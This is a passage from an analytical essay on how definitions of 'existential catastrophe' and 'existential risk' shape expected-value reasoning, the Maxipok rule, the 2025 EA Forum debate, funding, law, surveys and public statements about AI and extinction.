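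That second result is 0.1 too high because the formula treats every catastrophe as worthless, even though poor survival is worth 10. Catastrophes contribute 5 to expected value before the project (0.50 × 10) and 4.9 after it (0.49 × 10). Adding a third term of −0.1 for value within the catastrophe class brings the total back to 0.9.

| What counts as a catastrophe | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Value within the catastrophe class | Total |
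| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction only | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Extinction and poor survival | 1.0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

(The longer formula given earlier measures existential impact against the average catastrophe instead of against zero. It splits the same 0.9 into about 0.93 and −0.03.)

The definition does matter to people who follow Maxipok, because they consider only the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The next table compares three projects that each move one percentage point of probability.

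| Where the probability moves | Gain in expected value | Risk reduction if only extinction counts | Risk reduction if poor survival also counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor survival to best future | 0.9 | None | 1 point |
| Extinction to poor survival | 0.1 | 1 point | None |
| Extinction to best future | 1.0 | 1 point | 1 point |

If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, someone who follows Maxipok will choose to turn extinction into poor survival, which gains 0.1, over turning poor survival into the best future, which gains 0.9. If poor survival also counts, they will make the better choice. The broader definition works well here because poor survival is worth 10, which is much closer to the value of extinction (0) than to that of the best future (100). If poor survival were worth 90, the two gains would swap and the narrower definition would lead to the better choice.

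Pass marks have a similar effect. If inspectors judge a school only by its pass rate, raising the pass mark will lead teachers to concentrate on different pupils, even though the new mark doesn't change what any pupil knows.

### Differences between one catastrophe and another

The probability of existential catastrophe also doesn't reflect how bad the catastrophes would be. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 10% and the average catastrophe is worth −50, which is much worse than extinction. A project leaves the chance at 10% but raises the average to −20. Expected value rises by 3 (0.10 × 30), yet under the classification the project has no existential impact and no trajectory impact. If avoiding catastrophe leads to a future worth 100, this gain is as large as cutting the risk from 10% to 8%.

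The average could improve this much without life getting better in any particular future. At first, half of the 10% might be extinction, worth 0, and half might be a future of mass torture, worth −100. If the project reduces the chance of torture from 5% to 2% and raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 8%, the average value of a catastrophe rises from −50 to −20. Total existential risk is still 10%, so someone who saw only that figure would think nothing had changed.

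People who worry about such futures often talk about "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In one EA Forum discussion, a commenter classed s-risks as existential risks. Another objected that most people who talk about existential risk mean extinction or permanent human disempowerment, even if the formal definition includes more. A proposed compromise was the label "hellish existential catastrophe", which makes clear that some s-risks are existential risks but have a feature most existential risks lack. That feature may be a reason to prioritize them.

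The label is useful because a single figure can hide the worst outcomes, but the label doesn't cover every s-risk. If 99% of people in a galaxy-wide civilisation flourished and 1% lived in agony, the suffering would be astronomical, but on many theories of value the civilisation would still have achieved most of its potential. People who give strong priority to preventing suffering would want to know about such an outcome whether or not it counts as an existential catastrophe.

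### Rules of thumb for people who can't do the calculation

Nobody can estimate the expected value of the whole future with much precision, so people may need simpler rules. Cotton-Barratt defends Maxipok as a rule of thumb for this reason, and thinks it should be judged against rival rules rather than by a single counterexample. But he has argued against the claim that nearly everyone trying to do good impartially should adopt it, because other rules may work better.

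He wouldn't discard Maxipok just because he knew that better actions exist. He would want practical guidance for finding them, and he complained that MacAskill and Assadi hadn't argued that people who tried to follow their suggestions would do better than people who followed Maxipok. Their Strong World Government case, in which protecting against extinction makes the future permanently worse, shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often.

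Suppose that, over a hundred decisions, people who follow Maxipok choose the worse option 5 times and lose 4 units of value each time. People who try to estimate expected value directly choose the worse option 30 times and lose 1 unit each time. The first group loses 20 units in total and the second loses 30, so Maxipok is the better rule even though its mistakes are larger. Nobody can collect the real figures, because the results would take thousands of years to arrive.

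A generally good rule can also have known exceptions. Once people recognise that a decision resembles Strong World Government, they have no reason to follow Maxipok just because it usually works.

Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought the rule makes cooperation easier, because it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on which values to entrench, or even on how to decide.

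This is a good argument for treaties to prevent extinction but a weaker one for Maxipok, which also covers permanent dystopias. Each of those governments might regard permanent domination by one of the others as a dystopia, so they could all endorse the rule and still disagree about what it prohibits. The argument therefore fits the narrow view's category better.

Rivals can sometimes agree to postpone a lock-in without agreeing on what should eventually happen. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. A government could support the ban just to stop its rivals from getting there first.

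### Grand challenges and better lock-ins

MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the long-term future to work on "grand challenges", events that put at least 0.1% of expected value at stake. They present this as the next shift in focus after two earlier ones. Fears of nuclear winter in the late twentieth century led people to think about extinction in general, and Bostrom then broadened the subject to existential risk.

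In the three-future example, 0.1% of the expected value is 0.035. A decision passes that threshold if it moves about 0.04 percentage points of probability from poor survival to the best future, or 0.035 points from extinction to the best future. The project that makes catastrophes less terrible also passes easily, because it raises expected value from 85 to 88, or by about 3.5%, if the other 90% of probability is on a future worth 100. People can therefore compare all three kinds of improvement on one scale.

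People still have to estimate expected value, but a rough estimate is usually enough to tell whether a decision might change it by one part in a thousand. A threshold set as a percentage of expected value becomes useless if good and bad futures nearly cancel out. If a future worth 100 and one worth −100 are equally likely, expected value is zero, so any change passes the threshold.

People also can't tell from the category which option to choose. Strong World Government is a grand challenge because the governments' decision changes expected value by about 4%. Knowing this would persuade the governments to take the decision seriously, but they could still vote the wrong way.

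MacAskill and Assadi propose a broader principle to guide action: "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". Avoiding negative lock-ins can mean changing when people make irreversible decisions. For example, international limits on AI development or computing power might give humanity more time to deliberate before anyone builds AGI.

Improving a lock-in means making what gets locked in better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest using AI to help people reflect on their values, and perhaps building AI that is better than any human at devising new ethical arguments. They also want responsible, humble and morally motivated people to design any permanent institutions, rather than ideologues or potential dictators. Few people would object to that goal, but rivals are likely to disagree about who counts as an ideologue.

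In Strong World Government, the new principle would encourage negotiators to look for a third option, such as a world government whose powers expire after 20 years. That is better advice than Maxipok. If no third option exists, the principle doesn't determine which option to choose, because extinction is also permanent. The negotiators would still have to calculate expected value, comparing a guaranteed loss of 5% with a 1% chance of losing everything.

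### The debate week of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, hosted a debate about whether to prioritise extinction risk. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked users to vote on the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...".

Three footnotes defined the terms. "On the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder with no existing preference would achieve the most. "Our" and "we" meant all intelligent life originating from Earth, including digital minds. Increasing the value of surviving futures meant doing so "through means other than extinction risk reduction".

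Tremlett's earlier post *Announcing* counted irreversibly bad futures, such as one under an immortal dictator, under improving the future. This put much of what Bostrom and Ord call existential risk on the opposite side from extinction. The post also treated the two options as mutually exclusive, because otherwise people who thought preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would have had to vote neutral.

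The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, an index of the week's posts, lists 175 comments on the thread and 154 on a symposium with MacAskill and other guests. Users voted by placing themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Best of*, a round-up of the week, showed the final result as a picture, but the comments suggest that even exact figures would have been hard to interpret.

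Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, thought the choice was less clear-cut than people assumed. He said human extinction is very hard to bring about, so much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from events that wouldn't kill everyone. Everyday policy work on these risks covers many kinds of threat at once.

Cotton-Barratt partly rejected the question because much of people's work affects both sides. He voted to disagree, although he thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. He expected that most AI takeovers would leave some earthly intelligence in existence, even if only the AI itself, so they would not count as extinction under the footnote. Another user thought Cotton-Barratt must have misread the scale.

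William Kiely complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the statement. Under the footnote's definition, AI could kill every human this century without causing an "extinction", provided the AI continued to exist. He ignored the footnote and voted "fairly strongly agree". Kiely and Cotton-Barratt voted on opposite sides partly because they used different definitions, and their votes don't show whether they would have funded different work.

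Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that replacing humans with AI would count as extinction if the AI had no moral value. Cotton-Barratt didn't like building a moral judgement into the question. He asked whether some value in a small part of the AI system would be enough to prevent an "extinction".

MacAskill had expected the word to cause trouble. He suggested distinguishing four goals: ensuring that intelligent life has any future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. Cotton-Barratt suggested putting survival and human control on one side of the debate, and improvements to either kind of future on the other. This would have put preventing AI takeover on the same side as preventing extinction.

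Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing with the statement but said he would lean towards agreeing if it replaced "extinction" with "existential" and "survive" with "thrive". Changing the definitions would have reversed his vote without changing his beliefs about the future.

Darren McKee called the question a false dichotomy and gave democracy promotion as an example of work that might help with both. A commenter on *Announcing* compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which can kill you or leave you alive but much worse off, and pointed out that safer driving protects you from both. According to a note collected on the EA Forum, activities with mixed purposes seem to have more leverage for improving the future than those that do little to make survival more likely.

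jackva, a forum user, went further and said that reducing uncertainty about the question had no clear benefit, because few projects predictably fall on one side. This is a fair criticism of using the vote to choose between AI safety projects. Some projects do fall mainly on one side, though. A refuge stocked for a pandemic mostly affects whether people survive, while work on the treatment of digital minds may have little effect on survival and a large effect on what survival is like.

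The debate was more useful where participants explained what they thought people could achieve. Tremlett wasn't convinced that anyone could reliably improve the long-term future except by preventing extinction. He also worried that he would probably dislike visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago. Ozzie Gooen feared that many attempts to improve the future would be zero-sum, since giving people with one set of values more of the universe leaves less for everyone else. Derek Shiller saw many opportunities for thoughtful people to influence decisions that would lock in a trajectory, because few people were thinking about them.

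Other participants disagreed about whether survival is good. John Salter expected the far future to be worse than nothing on average, which would make reducing extinction risk harmful. Greg Colbourn asked why Salter didn't try to increase the risk. Salter replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules of thumb, such as not lying or killing people. Michael St Jules pointed out that Salter could argue against work to prevent extinction without breaking those rules.

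### Three hard cases

Few people dispute how to classify an asteroid that kills everyone. The next table shows how each view would classify three less obvious cases.

| Case | Broad view | Separate-class view | Narrow view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over but spares humans | Existential catastrophe if the AI's future is nearly worthless | Same, although *What We Owe the Future* would call preventing it a trajectory change | Not extinction |
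| A small group seizes power permanently | Existential catastrophe if the expected loss is large enough | Existential catastrophe if the regime is nearly worthless, otherwise a trajectory change | Not extinction |
| A legal status for digital minds becomes permanent | Existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of the future's value | Mostly a trajectory change | Not extinction |

MacAskill and Assadi count some AI takeovers as existential catastrophes even when humans survive. In their example, a superintelligent AI creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. A commenter on *Announcing* tentatively put the chance that a takeover would kill nearly all humans within a century at one third. If the probability of takeover is 9% and the survivors' future is always nearly worthless, the existential risk from AI takeover is also 9%.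 By the commenter's estimate, takeovers that kill nearly all humans account for only 3 percentage points of that risk.

Someone trying to prevent takeover can ignore the difference, because the same work addresses all 9%. The difference matters more to someone trying to ensure that any AI that takes over spares humans. If they succeed completely, the 3% chance of mass death falls to zero while existential risk stays at 9%. Readers need both figures to see that billions of people would be safer even though the long-run future had barely improved.

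The same commenter thought that some AI takeovers would be worse than the destruction of all life on Earth, even if the AI kept most humans alive, because aliens might otherwise use much of the space that the AI would occupy. The commenter expected those aliens to share our preferences more than the AI would. Someone who agrees would classify such a takeover as an existential catastrophe under the broad definition, but would also want to record that it was worse than extinction.

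Whether a permanent seizure of power counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the rulers are expected to do. Suppose the future was worth 80.5 in expectation before the takeover, and the new regime is equally likely to produce a future worth 5 or 60. Expected value falls to 32.5, a loss of about 60%. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss of expected value but not if it is 90%, and anyone who could prevent it would have the same reason to do so either way.

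If the takeover has already happened, people may still be able to improve the regime. Persuading the rulers to protect minorities, for example, might triple the value of the future, from 5 to 15. A future worth 15 could still count as an existential catastrophe, so the improvement would have no value under Maxipok, though it would under the principle of improving lock-ins.

The legal status of digital minds is harder to classify because a law could give them too little protection or too much power. During the debate week, JackM compared digital minds to farmed animals, which suffer because of how people use them, not because anyone wants them to suffer. Dylan Richardson replied that animals evolved for other purposes, whereas people could design digital servants to enjoy their work. JackM answered that we don't understand consciousness well enough to know whether we had succeeded.

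On the narrow view, even a terrible law would not cause extinction. But if a civilisation of digital minds outlived humanity, whether it met Greaves's test for survival would still depend on whether those minds were sentient.

On the broad view, two very similar laws could fall on opposite sides of the line. Suppose digital minds make up 99% of everyone who will ever live, and their lives could be as good as human lives. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe is losing 50% of the future's value, a permanent law that makes their lives 50% less valuable isn't one, because it destroys 49.5% of that value. A law that makes their lives 51% less valuable destroys about 50.5%, so it is one. The second law is only slightly worse, and reducing the harm to digital minds from 50% to 40% would do far more good than keeping it from rising from 50% to 51%.

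## How the definitions affect funding and public argument

The definition of existential catastrophe can change how people describe a project, and so what donors, voters and lawmakers think they are supporting, even though it doesn't change how much good the project would do. Someone who gives money to reduce "existential risk" may have asteroid impacts in mind, while the recipient studies dictatorships. A newspaper may report the results of a poll that asked only about extinction as the public's estimate of existential risk.

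### How funders describe their work

Funders have used several terms for this work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, for years grouped its work on AI and pandemics under "global catastrophic risks". That label also covers disasters from which civilisation would recover, so the organisation could fund pandemic preparedness without deciding whether any pandemic could end humanity. The Long-Term Future Fund has described its goal as improving civilisation's long-term trajectory, mainly through grants that address global catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has both aims in its name.

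Power concentration and digital minds don't fit easily into the category of catastrophe, and some funders now support work on them separately. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added "freedom" and "fairness" tracks to its main grant round. That year Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, joined other funders in offering grants for research on whether digital systems could be sentient. Someone who studies how AI might help a small group seize power could apply to a freedom track without showing that the regime would last forever. If a funder supported only work to prevent extinction, the same applicant would have to explain how the regime would end up killing everyone.

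Applicants can learn from a funder's description of its remit what it will consider. The description doesn't show that its wording caused any grant, because a funder may choose its causes first and name them later. The grant that the Future of Life Institute recommended for Foresight's existential hope programme is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a programme with a different name might also have received it.

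An organisation's explanation of why it changed its priorities is better evidence about its motives. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group founded by researchers at Harvard, described its purpose in 2022 as mitigating existential risk and promoting the flourishing of future generations. For 2023 it planned to give existential risk more weight relative to its work on "other long-term trajectory changes". The word "other" implies that existential risk is one kind of trajectory change, as Beckstead thought, but the group still ranked it above the rest.

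Its reasons had little to do with definitions. Powerful AI seemed likely to arrive sooner than the group had expected, policymakers had started to take AI seriously after the release of ChatGPT, and researchers agreed more than before about what might help. The group did say that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to work explicitly about longtermism after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist causes. This is the group's own impression, and the scandal presumably damaged the term's reputation because of the people associated with it, not because of its meaning.

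Arepo argues that the terminology biases people's priorities, and counts some "permanent" states as premature extinction. If a shortage of coal, oil and minerals traps humanity on Earth, for example, humanity will die out much sooner than if it had spread through space. Most of the lost value comes from dying out early rather than from poorer lives in the meantime. A funder who agreed might move work on recovering from a collapse of civilisation into its extinction programme, where different staff would read the applications. Wording could plausibly affect funding in this way. Researchers could test this by sending the same proposal to reviewers under different headings and comparing the scores.

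### Cost estimates that count only extinction

The definition can also change the estimates donors see of how much good their money would do. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, starts from Bostrom's broad definition but models every existential risk as a risk of extinction. He says that many of the estimates he examines have the same restriction. He adds that the value left after other catastrophes may be small, that including those catastrophes would make the models much more complicated, and that readers may take his conclusions to be about extinction alone.

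One of the estimates comes from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for a million years. Thorstad's complaint is that humanity might die of something else in the meantime, so preventing a pandemic saves fewer future lives than they supposed. If the programme reduces biological risk in every century, the number of life-years it adds is:

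10¹² × 0.01b ÷ [r × (r − 0.01b)]

Here b is the chance per century of a biological catastrophe, and r is the chance per century of an existential catastrophe of any kind. If b is 0.5% and r is 20%, the programme adds about 1.25 billion life-years at $200 each. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year, so on these figures the donor should choose global health.

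Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 20% is a risk of permanent dystopia in which people go on living, so the risk of extinction is 10%. If the donor counts every year of life, r should be 10%, and the programme adds about five billion life-years at $50 each, which beats the benchmark. If the donor counts only years lived outside a dystopia, r should be 20%, and the cost is again $200 each. Both calculations make sense, but a donor who sees only a "cost per life-year" can't tell which one the analyst used.

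The published estimates of r make such a mix-up easy because they cover different outcomes. Thorstad claims that many longtermists put existential risk this century at about 15–20%, citing Ord's one in six and a median of 19% from attendees at a 2008 Oxford conference. He also mentions the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the chance of civilisational collapse at 50%. Ord's figure includes permanent dystopias, while the conference figure is for human extinction. Civilisation could collapse without leading to either.

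The 19% figure was a guess about extinction by people at a conference, but it seems to have later been reported as an institute's estimate of existential risk. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), a news item about Thorstad's work, gives a chance of nearly one in five of "existential risk occurring this century" and attributes the estimate to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

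The phrase "existential risk occurring" also confuses a risk with the event. Convergence Analysis found the same confusion in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper, which assumes that each pandemic of a certain type has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues pointed out that this could mean either that one in ten thousand of these pandemics causes extinction or that one in ten thousand carries some risk of it. They thought the second reading was implausible because any global pandemic must carry at least a tiny risk of extinction.

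### What "existential risk" means to lawyers and the public

If a law doesn't define a term, courts often give it its ordinary meaning. In *The Ordinary Meaning of Existential Risk* (2022), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, researchers at the Legal Priorities Project, therefore asked how people ordinarily understand and use "existential risk", and how lawmakers might take this into account.

Organisations that explain the term to the public have defined it in different ways. The Future of Life Institute has defined an existential risk on its website as one that could eliminate all of humanity, or at least kill large parts of the population and leave the survivors unable to rebuild to current living standards. This definition covers more than extinction, but it still requires mass death. It therefore excludes a bloodless, permanent dictatorship, which is one of the standard examples of an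 existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom's own wording has varied too. IEET pointed out that his 2002 paper, which introduced the broad definition, also describes an existential risk as one "where humankind as a whole is imperiled". Someone who read only that line would probably think of extinction. More recently, *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, gives Bostrom's definition and notes that it includes irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios". The review then limits its discussion to the existential risks related to extinction, and says it may therefore use the two terms interchangeably. A reader who looks up a single passage could miss that explanation.

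The US Congress has used the narrow definition in at least one law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Its broader category, global catastrophic risk, covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation globally. Under the Act, a permanent world dictatorship is therefore not an existential risk, although it might be a global catastrophic one.

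The Act requires officials to assess both categories, so the narrow definition doesn't by itself exclude the dictatorship from their work. The list of threats probably matters more than the definition. It includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies, and officials could most easily cover a dictatorship as something that a new technology makes possible.

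The Legal Priorities Project used "existential risk" more broadly, giving as examples the risks from nuclear weapons, biological weapons, unaligned AI and totalitarianism. It described the then-forthcoming Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations as gathering states' existing duties to mitigate existential risk. It was also preparing a paper arguing that international law already obliges states to mitigate this risk.

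The scope of such a duty would depend heavily on the definition. A duty to prevent extinction might require a government to monitor dangerous pathogens. The same government could use a duty to prevent permanent totalitarianism to justify interfering in another country's politics, and the two governments would probably disagree about which of them posed the threat.

### What surveys measure

Several surveys that describe their subject as existential risk ask only about extinction. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports answers from 395 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. These figures don't measure how likely they thought a permanent dictatorship was.

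Rethink Priorities (2024) surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain and asked them to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is based on a similar question put to about 300 people. It counted respondents as aware of existential risk from AI if they named AI, "robots" or "computers" among their three events, but not if they named only "technology".

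An open question has the advantage of not putting the idea of AI into anyone's head. But suppose a respondent expects AI to help a government rule the world permanently, and doesn't expect it to kill everyone. They would correctly leave AI off a list of causes of extinction. The Observatory would then record them as unaware of existential risk from AI, even though the outcome that worries them is an existential catastrophe under the broad definition.

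In its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asks a wider question: how likely is AI to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? In the 2023 edition, the median answer was 5%. Since the question joins two outcomes with "or", readers can't work out from the answer how likely respondents think extinction is. A researcher who puts extinction at 1% and disempowerment without extinction at 9% gives the same answer, 10%, as one who puts them at 9% and 1%. A headline that reported either answer as "a 10% chance of extinction" would overstate the researcher's estimate, by a factor of ten in the first case.

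Another version of the question was about the same outcomes, but caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was higher, at 10%, although a more specific cause can't be more likely than AI in general. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, the difference suggests that a question's wording can affect answers by more than its literal meaning would justify.

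*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares its results with those of the AI researchers. It surveyed people before and after a science book talk at Harvard in March 2026 and matched the two sets of answers for 89 of them. Like the survey of researchers, it asked about extinction or severe disempowerment and reported the answers as views on existential risk. The similar wording makes this comparison more informative than one with a poll about extinction alone, though people who choose to attend a book talk may not be typical of the public.

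Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey came closer to the broad definition. He asked people working on long-term risks from AI how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", either because humanity did too little technical safety research or because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first cause and 30% for the second, much higher than the 5% from AI Impacts. The wording can explain only part of the gap, because Bensinger's 44 respondents had chosen to work on these risks and so were probably more worried to begin with.

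| Outcome in the question | Would permanent rule by AI over surviving humans count? | Would a permanent human dictatorship count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | No | No |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species | Yes | Unclear, since some humans would still have power |
| A future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Yes, if that future is bad enough | Yes, if it is bad enough and has the cause named in the question |

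One person's answers can show the effect of wording because they rule out differences between respondents. In April 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within that time.

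A journalist could therefore have described Christiano as giving "doom" a probability of 20% or 46%. Even his figures for a takeover and for the death of most people mostly concern different events. He attributed 11 points of the 20% to a takeover, so on his estimates a takeover has an even chance of killing most people, and nearly half the risk of mass death comes from other causes. None of the figures is strictly an estimate of extinction, since most people could die without everyone dying. They are also several years old, and he called them unstable at the time.

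Surveys can also use "existential" for events that are too mild for Bostrom's definition. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked registered US voters and AI experts about 18 scenarios, and counted the collapse of civilisation among the existential ones. Neither Bostrom nor Ord would call a collapse an existential catastrophe unless it was permanent. Both groups thought the existential scenarios were less likely but more harmful than economic or ethical ones, such as economic instability or loss of privacy. Voters thought the existential scenarios were more likely than experts did. Some of this difference could come from how long each group imagined the collapse would last.

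### What public statements say

The best-known public statement on the subject refers to "extinction" rather than "existential risk". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit anyone to a view on dystopias or wasted potential.

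A critic in Salon (2023) thought the plain wording hid a particular set of beliefs. The article says many notable signatories held more than one of the ideologies Torres calls "TESCREAL", though it accepts that not everyone who signed was a TESCREAList. It also says at least 90% of the center's funding came from the same community, and it credits people in that community, such as Bostrom, with developing and popularising the worry that AI could cause extinction.

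This may explain why some signatories cared about extinction, but it doesn't give the sentence a second meaning. People who wanted to protect their grandchildren and people who wanted to settle the galaxy could both agree with it. The wording would mislead only if someone later cited the signatures to support a goal the sentence doesn't mention.

Two appeals from 2025 each listed several separate concerns. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It named economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, national security risks and potential human extinction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released a month earlier, warned of dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment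 and systematic human rights violations.

With a list, signatories can see what they are being asked to worry about. A reader who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still support the ban because of the threat to freedom. But the number of signatures doesn't show how many people were worried about each item.

### The charge of equivocation

Critics say that advocates of reducing existential risk use the term in two senses, winning attention with the threat of extinction and then claiming the same priority for a much wider class of outcomes. That class may include a society in which billions of people live pleasant lives but never achieve some enormous potential.

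Someone might argue that preventing existential catastrophe should be a global priority, that permanently entrenching mediocre values would be an existential catastrophe, and that preventing this should therefore be a global priority too. A listener who took the first claim to be about everyone dying can accept both claims as they understood them without accepting the conclusion.

The argument can still work for listeners who fear extinction mainly because of the lost future, but not for those thinking of the deaths. Research on public attitudes suggests that people's reasons vary. In the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), researchers who had studied how people judge extinction reported that most people treated its long-term consequences as the key consideration when they assumed the future would be extraordinarily long and good. They concluded that the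 public's views about how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about the question. Advocates therefore can't assume that people who are horrified by extinction are thinking of the loss of a long future.

The public seems to care about preventing extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, who considered preventing extinction a priority for society. But these results concern only extinction, so citing them as support for preventing every kind of existential catastrophe would blur the distinction that the broad definition is accused of erasing.

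It is less clear that a focus on extinction attracts useful attention. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) describes a field that has drawn media and policy interest and large private funding, but whose definitions have generally done little more than stress the scale of the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages centred on existential risk have not mobilised the public in any lasting way. It attributes this to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any connection between extinction stories and their own lives. Its authors work in advocacy and communications and favour a different kind of message, so they have a stake in this conclusion. The two accounts are compatible, since a warning can impress journalists and donors without mobilising the public.

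Loose usage is easy to document, but most examples are the opposite of what the critics allege. The surveys and the academic review use the term "existential risk" to discuss extinction. Readers may therefore think the term is narrower than its definition, which is confusing but doesn't win support for work on dystopias. The estimates that Thorstad examines are closer to what the critics describe. They count the lives that extinction would prevent, but people cite them to show the value of reducing existential risk in general.

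Defenders of the broad definition can reply that nobody has hidden it. Bostrom published it in 2002, and the Alignment Forum's reference entry quotes it. MacAskill and Assadi say in *Beyond Existential Risk* that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe, "despite the connotation of the term". Cremer and Kemp, among the field's sharpest critics, also say that the dominant approach defines existential risk by loss of value rather than extinction.

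This is a good answer to an accusation of secrecy, but a weaker one to the complaint that people are misled, because few people who hear the phrase in a speech will have read a philosophy paper from 2002. Even specialists may find its meaning unclear. Greaves opens her survey of the definitions by noting that people increasingly appeal to existential catastrophe in discussions of emerging technologies, although "it is not completely clear what this notion amounts to".

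Some people who use the broad definition have tried to prevent the confusion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised saying "extinction" when that is what one means, and Convergence Analysis repeated the advice in 2020 because people often said "existential risk" when they meant extinction. People trying to expand their cause by stealth would have little reason to recommend this. The Center for AI Safety's sentence follows the advice, but several of the later surveys still use "existential risk" to mean extinction.

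The evidence supports a charge of carelessness much better than one of deliberate bait and switch. To test whether the carelessness matters, researchers could ask half of a group of donors to support work on "existential risk" and the other half to support work on "extinction and permanent dystopia", then show both halves the same list of projects. If many people in the first half withdrew their money after seeing a project on voting rights for digital minds, the term "existential risk" would have led them to support something they didn't mean to fund.
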